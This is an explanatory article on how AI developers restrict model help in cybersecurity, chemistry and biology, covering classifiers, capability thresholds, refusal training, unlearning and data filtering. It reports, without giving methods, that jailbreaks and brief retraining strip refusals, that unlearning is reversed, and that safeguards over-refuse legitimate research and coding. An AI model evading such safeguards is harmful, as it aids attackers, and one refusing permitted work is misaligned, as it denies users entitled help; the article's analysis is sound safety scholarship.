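# Restricting cybersecurity, chemistry and biology assistance in AI models: how the safeguards work and whether they can be disabled

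## What it means to restrict a model's hazardous capabilities

Capability gating means letting people use an AI model in general while blocking, weakening or limiting to selected users its help in a few hazardous fields. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks on their own. Developers restrict help with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry because a model that is useful for ordinary work in those fields can also help someone attack a network or make a weapon.

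### Why developers gate a capability and release the model

A vaccine researcher whose virus cultures keep dying and a person trying to grow a virus as a weapon both need someone to find the mistake in their procedure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of three models, lists laboratory skill as one of the main bottlenecks for a would-be attacker, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". Tacit knowledge is what scientists learn at the bench and rarely write down. A model that can explain why an experiment failed supplies some of this knowledge to whoever asks, and a developer can't easily remove that ability for the attacker while keeping it for the researcher.

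The overlap is even greater in cybersecurity. Before repairing a program, an engineer has to find the flaw and often has to demonstrate that it is real, and an attacker starts with the same two steps.

The simplest way to restrict a model's hazardous capabilities is to withhold the model, and developers sometimes do that for a while. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. But most people want a model for spreadsheets, essays and ordinary code, and withholding it denies them those uses and the company revenue. OpenAI also makes a security argument for release. It reports that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access gives defenders time to repair their systems. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument. It also says the opportunity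 may narrow as models' offensive skills improve, and two months later it released a model whose offensive skills were much stronger.

Anthropic's release of June 2026 shows what a gate amounts to. The company put out one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with automated checks that hand requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model. Claude Mythos 5 went to approved cybersecurity partners without the cyber safeguards. (Fable 5 is also the model at the centre of that month's suspension, when the US government acted on a reported bypass.)

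### The vocabulary

Something is *dual-use* when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, often through the same request. A program that lists every open connection on an office network helps the administrator close unneeded ones, but it would also help an intruder choose one to exploit. *Uplift* is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. Giving the boiling point of ethanol provides no uplift, since any chemistry textbook has it, but identifying from a photograph which step of a school experiment went wrong may provide a lot.

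A cinema website's chatbot that is forbidden to reveal how films end can illustrate the other terms. A *safeguard* is anything the cinema does to protect the endings, such as training the chatbot to decline, screening messages or barring a visitor who keeps trying. One common safeguard is a *classifier*, a smaller automated system that judges whether a message falls in the forbidden category. A *jailbreak* is a wording that gets the chatbot to reveal an ending, and it is *universal* if it works for every film on the programme. *Red-teaming* is paying somebody to look for jailbreaks before the site opens. A *false positive* is the refusal of a permitted question, such as what time the film ends.

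*Recall* is the share of forbidden cases that a classifier catches. If 100 messages try to get a film's ending and the classifier blocks 90, its recall is 90%. Recall means little unless false positives are also reported, because a classifier that blocked every message would have perfect recall but make the cinema's chatbot useless.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user gives GPT-5.6 the code of a web shop and asks it to find weaknesses and show that they are real. How much OpenAI allows depends first on the account. It allows more to people who have verified their identity and joined its Trusted Access for Cyber program, and it can apply tighter blocking to accounts with a suspicious record. A fast classifier then checks whether the message concerns cybersecurity or biology. Because this one does, it goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a model OpenAI trained to classify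 content within a taxonomy of threats and block the high-risk part. OpenAI also trained the main model to help people review code for flaws but to refuse to build malware or run a long automated attack on someone else's live system. On the two larger models in the family, additional classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer, checks the content, and either resumes or blocks it. A user whose request is blocked can retry it on a less capable model, which is called a *fallback* arrangement. Afterwards, automated systems look for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal, and may pass the account to a human reviewer, who can restrict or ban it.

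OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company's coding tool, Codex, automatically routes high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2, without the user having to retry.

### Defense in depth

All of those checks make mistakes, so developers rely on several, an approach that security engineers call defense in depth. An attacker who gets past one check meets another. If one check misses 1 in 10 harmful requests, and a second misses 1 in 10 of those that the first let through, only 1 in 100 harmful requests gets past both.

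That multiplication holds only if the checks fail for different reasons. OpenAI publishes enough numbers to see how far they do. On a deliberately difficult set of biology cases, its monitors had a recall of 87.7% on users' prompts, 89.7% on the model's answers and 94.8% overall. Had the two checks failed independently, they would together have missed about 1.3% of cases (12.3% of 10.3%) and caught nearly 99%. In cybersecurity the figures were 74.9% for prompts, 79.8% for answers and 80.6% overall, where independence would have given about 95%. So checking both ends of the conversation helped noticeably in biology and hardly at all in cybersecurity, where a case that got past one check usually got past the other. (This takes "overall" to mean that at least one check caught the case. OpenAI doesn't spell that out, but it is the natural reading, since the overall figure is higher than both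 of the others.)

These numbers cover only the monitors, and only on hard cases, so they understate how well the whole system would perform in ordinary use. OpenAI also trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them, so that each is more likely to catch what the other misses.

Another argument for layered safeguards is OpenAI's claim that "severe harm requires a chain of successful steps". In biology, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many stages, so one answer that gets through matters less than frequent refusals and the risk of losing the account. In cybersecurity, it expects a serious operation to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the effort required rises steeply and the quality of the work drops.

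The biology half of this argument is a hypothesis, as OpenAI acknowledges, and it is hard to test. The cybersecurity half depends heavily on the attacker having to get past the safeguards separately at each step. A universal jailbreak works on every step, so a long chain then protects little better than a short one. OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding one slow and expensive. Reviewing accounts offers some protection, because hundreds of odd requests from one customer can look suspicious even when each got past the filters.

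OpenAI now uses "defense in depth" to describe more than safeguards against misuse by customers. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the term also covers the isolated environments in which the company trains its models and the monitoring of models that its own staff use.

### The thresholds that trigger gating

A model too weak to help an attacker doesn't need safeguards against misuse, so the large developers test each new model for dangerous skills and tie their safeguards to the results. They do this under written policies that they usually call safety frameworks. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two capability levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's short description, defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe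 harm and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new pathways. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
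| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Have sufficient safeguards before release | Have safeguards during development as well, and halt further development until it has specified them |

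In the biology row, OpenAI defines uplift relative to what a person could do with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots of this kind were in wide use. OpenAI does not measure chemistry separately. It considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biology tests and uses the results for both fields.

Anthropic was the first to apply its threshold. In May 2025 it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the third level in its Responsible Scaling Policy, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity at the time. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 to rely less on fixed levels and more on regular risk reports, but kept help with chemical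 and biological weapons as a capability that calls for safeguards. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". In its 2025 reports on the Gemini 2.5 models, it recorded early warnings for cybersecurity and later for such weapons, but did not conclude that the models had reached the levels.

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, a tool that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, became the first model OpenAI rated High in biology and chemistry. The decision appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes the reasoning: the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI had previously called its models safe because they lacked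 the dangerous capability. With ChatGPT agent, the safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time, meaning that if they failed, OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of capability as a reason to consider the model safe.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. The date is clear from OpenAI's own documents but less clear in press accounts. The company had placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, below High. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that in December the company was already planning as though new models could reach that level, and this planning is easy to mistake for a rating. GPT-5.2-Codex also stayed below High, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed a month after GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI calls it the first "general purpose model" with safeguards for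 High, which is also correct because GPT-5.3-Codex specialized in coding.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company lacks definitive evidence that the model has this level of capability but can't rule it out. The model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity benchmarks, which cover finding and exploiting flaws, running an attack from end to end, and doing so consistently. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks have no active defenders. The margin was thin in places. On the consistency benchmark, where GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short with 87%, the new model scored 90%, over 34 challenges. A High rating of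 this sort is best read as meaning that the model might be highly capable, which seems a reasonable basis for requiring precautions.

OpenAI had firmer evidence for the Critical rating of September 2026. In early August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra, and on September 1 it gave the model that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it decided for itself when they were strong enough. Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework. Although Critical is the highest level on its scale, OpenAI released GPT-6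 Astra to the public on September 3, along with its *Safety overview* (2026), and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

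## Deciding what to block in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

Once a developer has decided that a model needs safeguards, it has to decide which requests they should block. People usually ask a chatbot ordinary questions, such as why a cell culture died or whether a login page has a flaw, and hardly anyone asks directly for help causing a pandemic or a blackout. The developer therefore has to start with the harm it fears and work out which ordinary-looking requests might lead to it.

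### From a feared harm to a written rule

Developers start with a *threat model*, a description of who might attack, what they would have to do and where they would probably get stuck. The sticking points matter most, because an AI model adds little on steps the attacker could manage anyway. Anthropic defines threat models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and works with governments and private companies to test how much its models would help an attacker. Developers then write a policy on which kinds of request to allow or block, and build test cases to check whether the safeguards apply it correctly.

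For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mapped in particular depth the stages by which an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and had outside experts check the map. It also wrote four scenarios about entirely new biological threats, which no OpenAI model is yet thought to be able to create. After showing these scenarios to trusted outsiders, it drew up six test tasks. When testers attempted the tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts.

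OpenAI keeps the details of these scenarios private because a good account of how an attack could succeed would help an attacker. That seems right, but it means outsiders can read the resulting policy but not check whether it covers the steps that matter.

The resulting rules restrict activities, because a single request doesn't show whether it will lead to an outcome such as an epidemic. OpenAI can block troubleshooting of respiratory virus experiments, for example, but this also blocks people who run such experiments for good reasons. How many of those people there are, and how easily a safeguard can tell them from attackers, depends on the field.

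### Biology

OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 has two main pathways to biological harm: a novice acquires or makes a known agent and releases it, or an expert gets help to create, modify and release one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 instead divides the risk by whether the weapon is new. A model reaches "CB-1" if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches "CB-2" if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon.

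OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated help with troubleshooting and expects them to ask for it without ever mentioning a weapon. Its monitors therefore allow ordinary biology but block help that could make risky laboratory work succeed, such as fixing a respiratory virus experiment or improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin.

Models seem to have the skill that OpenAI is worried about. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, compared with an average of 22.1% for 36 virologists. An answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. OpenAI also asked scientists to write down procedures from their own laboratories and plant mistakes in them. The model scored 48% on that test, while the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%. On a similar test built from published procedures, it did worse than experts, scoring 43.5% against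 their 54%. These are all written tests, and a correct answer may not fix a real experiment.

The troubleshooting assumption fits novices better than experts. A novice can fail at dozens of points and has to keep asking for help, which gives the safeguards many chances to refuse. An expert may need only a few answers, and some evidence suggests that experts also get more out of the models. If both are true, frequent refusals protect least against the people the models could help most. Anthropic reports that specialists who tried a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards found errors of scale, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch such mistakes, while others carried them forward. Anthropic had already judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it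 placed the model below CB-2. It blocks more research biology on both models than on its weaker ones.

Some legitimate work looks dangerous, and even a perfect threat model would not solve that problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Someone planning a poisoning could ask for the same help. Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to present dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and cites an assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

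Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, then narrowed the block in August 2026 to allow many more questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework. It kept sending questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

### Chemistry

Anthropic and OpenAI both group chemistry with biology, but they publish much less evidence about chemistry than about biology. OpenAI reports how often GPT-5.6's monitors catch hazardous requests in biology and in cybersecurity, but gives no separate figure for chemistry. The automated weapons tests in Anthropic's system card are all about biology, covering viruses, DNA, RNA and the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy.

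Anthropic asked chemistry experts to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. A third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search. The biologists' median rating was 2. With so few chemists and such a wide split, their ratings don't establish whether the model would help a chemical attacker a great deal or not at all.

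The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, lists controlled chemicals in three schedules. The third is for chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, and it includes phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, because factories need it to make plastics. A safeguard that blocked every listed chemical would therefore stop a plastics engineer, and it would miss any toxic compound that isn't listed. The treaty avoids this problem by defining a chemical weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. A factory inspector can check quantities, but a classifier usually can't do so from a single question about a reaction.

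Grouping the two fields also hides a physical difference between them. A pathogen can multiply after its release, while a chemical attack is limited by how much of the substance the attacker can make and spread. A threat model for chemistry should therefore probably give more weight to obtaining materials and to large-scale production. OpenAI lists "scaling up a restricted process" among the kinds of help it blocks, but its public description otherwise gives little indication of how the chemical rules differ from the biological ones.

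### Cybersecurity

OpenAI plans for three kinds of cybersecurity catastrophe: an intrusion into industrial or infrastructure control systems, an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banking systems. It has in mind existing attackers, such as mid-tier states and criminal groups, that currently lack the skill, time or money for such an operation. It also wants to stop small, moderately skilled groups from attacking poorly protected systems in bulk.

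OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 allows security education, debugging, code review directed by a human, and the automation of a company's security operations. It prohibits malware, as well as some work that can have a legitimate purpose but is too dangerous if misused, such as long autonomous hunts for flaws and linked attacks on other people's live systems. Allowed and prohibited work can involve the same technical subject, so the distinction depends on how much the model does by itself, on what scale, and to whose computers.

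OpenAI can't decide what to block by subject because fixing a flaw and exploiting it begin with the same request. Suppose a hotel's website shows a reservation to anyone who types in its number. The hotel's engineer might give a model the code, ask whether the page checks the visitor's identity, and test it from a second account. A thief who had the code would do the same. They differ only afterward, when the engineer adds the missing check and the thief starts collecting guests' details. A safeguard that blocks the first question stops them both, but one that blocks only the collecting lets the thief learn about the flaw.

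Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups and responds to each differently. IT Brief New Zealand lists the groups as prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes prohibited use, for most of the company's models, as work that is almost always malicious and has little or no defensive value, such as writing ransomware.

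For the dual-use groups, Anthropic asks whether a skill helps attackers more than defenders. In June 2026, the classifiers treated requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocked them, along with a margin of probably harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The later Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text programmers write, but still blocks searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable files companies ship to customers. Anthropic reasons that a program's owner has the source code, while an outsider often has only the binary.

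This is a sensible but imperfect proxy. Anthropic accepts that some people examine binaries for innocent reasons. Attackers can also use the permitted route, because much of the internet runs on open-source software, whose source code anyone can download.

OpenAI is strict about a later step, showing that a flaw is real. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with standard safeguards, the model completed only 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% with the looser safeguards that OpenAI offers to verified defenders. An engineer without that access may be able to find a flaw with Astra's help, but will rarely get the model to produce a proof-of-concept exploit for it.

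### How the three fields compare

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information or a chain of actions | A long chain of laboratory steps, in which the right advice can rescue a failed one | Also a chain, with production in quantity near the end | A long chain that the model can increasingly carry out itself |
| Physical obstacles | Laboratory, materials and practical skill | Starting materials, equipment and quantity | Few, apart from computing resources and sometimes special hardware |
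| Harmless requests | Very common in health and education, and normal in professional research | Common in teaching and industry | Very common, and mixed into everyday programming |
| Visible intent | Rarely | Rarely, though quantities can be a clue | Sometimes, if the request shows who owns the target |
| What weaker tools provide | Published knowledge, but less of the advanced troubleshooting | Textbook knowledge, with little published measurement beyond that | Much of the flaw-finding, but less of the hardest exploitation |

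The biggest difference between biology and cybersecurity is that a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, while a person misusing biological advice still has to do lab work, which can fail. So while biology safeguards mostly withhold advice, cybersecurity safeguards must also stop the model from carrying out attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI reports that the model finished it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5. A real company would be harder to attack, because the institute had placed the model inside the network and nobody was defending it.

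The physical obstacles in biology may not last. For Astra, OpenAI brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to help identify which bottlenecks to monitor as models approach the Critical level, and laboratory automation was one of them. If a model could run the equipment, it would supply labor in biology too.

Intent is somewhat easier to judge in cybersecurity than in biology, because permission from a system's owner separates a security test from a break-in. A pathogen has no owner who could give such permission. But an attacker can lie about having permission or not mention the target. OpenAI also warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into something harmful, so it assesses the risk of the whole operation.

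How much a block achieves depends on what the user can get elsewhere. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones found the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, all eight models Anthropic lists could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its product, so this result calls for some caution. If it is right, blocking those requests on Fable 5 kept very little from an attacker. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic's assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities not available anywhere else.

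All three fields produce many harmless requests. Those in cybersecurity are especially hard to separate from other uses of a model, because any programmer may need to fix a security flaw. SC Media, drawing on coverage by The Register, reported complaints that Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged standard software development, computational work on the structure of biological molecules, and cybersecurity teaching materials. These complaints don't show how often harmless work is flagged, but they suggest that the problem extends well beyond professional hackers and virologists.

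These differences are a good reason to block more in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can often patch a flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading. Anthropic has moved in this direction. It allowed everyone to search for flaws in source code, and its August update kept advanced virology blocked.

### Does broad cyber access favor defenders?

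Cybersecurity is also the field where a developer can argue that blocking too much is dangerous. OpenAI made this argument as part of its case for releasing GPT-5.6, calling broad access to dual-use cyber capabilities "currently a net positive". A defender can start repairing a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while an attacker still has to turn the flaw into a reliable exploit, get past the target's other protections and avoid detection. A model that is good only at finding flaws therefore helps the defender more.

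OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol supported this view. The model spent days at a time searching well-protected software, including browsers, and found credible flaws, but it never produced a complete working attack on a real target. OpenAI attributed this mainly to the model's poor judgment about which flaws to pursue and how to develop them. Anthropic's comparison of models also supports the argument, because if attackers can already find many flaws with weaker tools, a strict block on the best models mostly denies help to people who follow the rules.

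The weak point is the phrase "well-protected", because OpenAI compares the model's defensive skills with its ability to attack hardened targets, and many organizations' systems aren't hardened. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 made significant gains in finding and exploiting flaws, potentially on a large scale, in targets without strong protection. The UK institute judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until someone writes a fix and they install it, and an attacker needs only one machine without the fix. Whether the effect is "net positive" therefore depends heavily on how quickly people install updates, which tests of a model's skill can't measure.

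The argument also became outdated with Astra, because a developer can no longer assume that its best model will find a flaw but fail to exploit it. OpenAI reports that within 12 hours Astra built a working exploit against a hardened operating system, a kind of exploit that GPT-5.6 had failed to build. When the security company Irregular tested both models on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so defenders still have some advantage.

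OpenAI still aimed to help defenders, but it limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to initial testers at first and planned to open them to verified defenders later. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* similarly offers approved users three levels of access. For the most capable models, the case for broad access has thus mostly become a case for giving defenders more access than everyone else, which depends on developers being able to tell who is a defender. In the meantime, OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work.

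## Safeguards inside the model: refusal training, filtered data and downloadable weights

A developer can block dangerous requests in the model itself or in the systems around it. To block them in the model, it can train the model to refuse, or try to ensure that the model lacks the knowledge to comply. Commercial developers mostly use refusal training, which is cheaper and easier to adjust later.

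### How refusal training works

Language models are trained in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions more accurate. To get good at predicting virology papers, a model has to learn some virology, so it learns hazardous material along with everything else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately".

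The second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant, and refusal training is part of it. The developer gathers prompts that its policy allows and prompts that it forbids, and decides what a good answer to each should be. It then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to help with the allowed prompts and decline the forbidden ones. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI took its biology examples from real conversations and from wholly or partly invented ones, and based them on scenarios covering many dangerous agents and risky procedures. It added more examples where earlier models had refused too little or too much.

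The harmless examples matter as much as the dangerous ones, because a model trained with only examples of refusals might refuse to tell a nurse how long norovirus survives on a door handle.

None of this requires the model to lose any knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over the underlying capabilities. If the cinema's chatbot has learned from thousands of film reviews, training it not to reveal endings changes what it tells visitors, but it can still predict how a review of *Psycho* continues.

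The hidden knowledge can come out in two ways. A user may find a wording that the refusal examples didn't prepare the model for, which is how a jailbreak works. Or someone who has the weights can simply train the model again until it stops refusing. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of further training, and sometimes far fewer, had consistently undone the existing protections against such retraining. (A step is one adjustment of the weights.)

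### GPT-5.6's refusal scores

OpenAI tests the model's own refusals in biology with the outer safeguards switched off. The first two rows below show the share of prompts on which the model avoided an unsafe answer, and the last row shows the share of harmless prompts it didn't refuse.

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
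| Severe | 0.900 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| Dual-use | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Harmless | 0.848 | 0.696 | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.989 |

The rate of unsafe answers to severe prompts rose from 4.2% in GPT-5.5 to 5.7% in GPT-5.6 Sol, while wrong refusals of harmless prompts fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. OpenAI calls the first change a "slight safety regression" and the second a meaningful improvement for low-risk work in advanced biology. It accepted this trade-off and relies on monitors outside the model to catch more of the unsafe answers.

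Better training can evidently improve both sides of this trade-off at once, at least for a while. GPT-5.4 wrongly refused 30% of harmless prompts, far more than GPT-5.5, yet was barely safer on severe prompts. GPT-5.5 also beat GPT-5.2 on all three measures. The dual-use results are less encouraging, because Sol scored the lowest of the four generations. On dual-use prompts, a model that becomes more helpful to a vaccine researcher will tend to become more helpful to an attacker too.

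An attacker's persistence matters more than the difference between 4.2% and 5.7%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 58% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer from GPT-5.5 and a 69% chance with Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI drew the prompts partly from red-teaming, so these are not rates for everyday use. But even after any plausible correction, refusal training alone would not be enough to stop someone who keeps trying.

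### Deleting knowledge after training

If refusals only hide the knowledge, developers can try to delete it through *unlearning*. They train a finished model to do badly on hazardous text while doing as well as before on everything else. Researchers often measure the result with the biology part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should get about 25% right by guessing.

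By that measure, unlearning works until someone trains the model again. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied a standard unlearning method to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy fell to 26%, almost exactly what guessing would give. After retraining on just 60 samples of the deleted material, accuracy rose back to 63%. A hardened version of the method held it to 36%, which is a real improvement, although retraining on 60 samples is a very small attack.

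*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on Llama 3, an open model from Meta. None prevented relearning once the testers tuned the retraining properly. This suggests that some defenses look strong mainly because their developers didn't attack them hard enough.

*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that unlearning teaches a model to suppress knowledge without erasing it, so retraining only has to remove the suppression. The paper proposes a method that limits which weights can change and reports better resistance to retraining. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work concluding that unlearning and ordinary safety training are about equally robust because both mostly obscure knowledge.

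### Filtering the training data

A more promising approach is to keep hazardous text out of pretraining, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training several models from scratch. The models were small and weak by current standards, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training data.

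The filter works in two stages. First, a program checks every document against a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and discards those it classifies as hazardous. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

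The strictest version did not use the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, 8 to 9% of the total. A looser version used the classifier in the last phase of training, where it removed about 5% of documents.

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On biology questions where they had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the other options, they scored at about chance. O'Brien and colleagues had prepared these tests with some care, because they had found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. (That is also a reason to be careful with the unlearning results above, since a model can score well over 25% without knowing any biology.)

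The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps. The models still resisted relearning it. The best protections that developers can add after training failed more than ten times sooner. One of these, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on harmless Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model for its own use. Retraining the filtered models on that text did not restore the missing knowledge.

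O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps isn't a lot. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. The researchers think it would be harder to get good text to train on. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, even though those are deliberately harmless. This argument is sensible for amateurs and small groups, but a state weapons program would already have the documents and the experts, so filtering protects much less against it.

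The researchers went further and trained the models on false information about the hazardous subjects, but this failed and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents discards useful text and still misses some hazardous material. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, which learned some basic French from the occasional French sentences in them. Similarly, if an otherwise ordinary article contains a hazardous paragraph, a document filter has to discard the whole article or keep the paragraph.

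Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, which had up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous skill, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a blank, so that the model neither read it nor learned to predict it.

An ordinary model would need about 7,000 times less training than the largest filtered model to become equally good at predicting medical text. When whole documents were filtered instead, the factor was only about 30. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of far larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They were slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse at other subjects.

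The results on retraining are harder to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, which found document filtering more than ten times as robust as the alternatives it tested. Here, undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing a leading unlearning method, while undoing the token filter took 13 times as much. The two teams used different subjects, tests and rival methods, so neither result refutes the other. Medicine is also a much broader subject than weapons-related biology, and a document filter probably leaves more of it behind. Still, the size of filtering's advantage depends on the subject and on whether the filter works on whole documents or individual tokens.

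Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, a model that had never seen medical tokens declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, and it didn't start declining other questions. They suggest that it learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. For token filtering, this result counts against the worry that a model won't recognize what it ought to refuse if it knows nothing about the subject. But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

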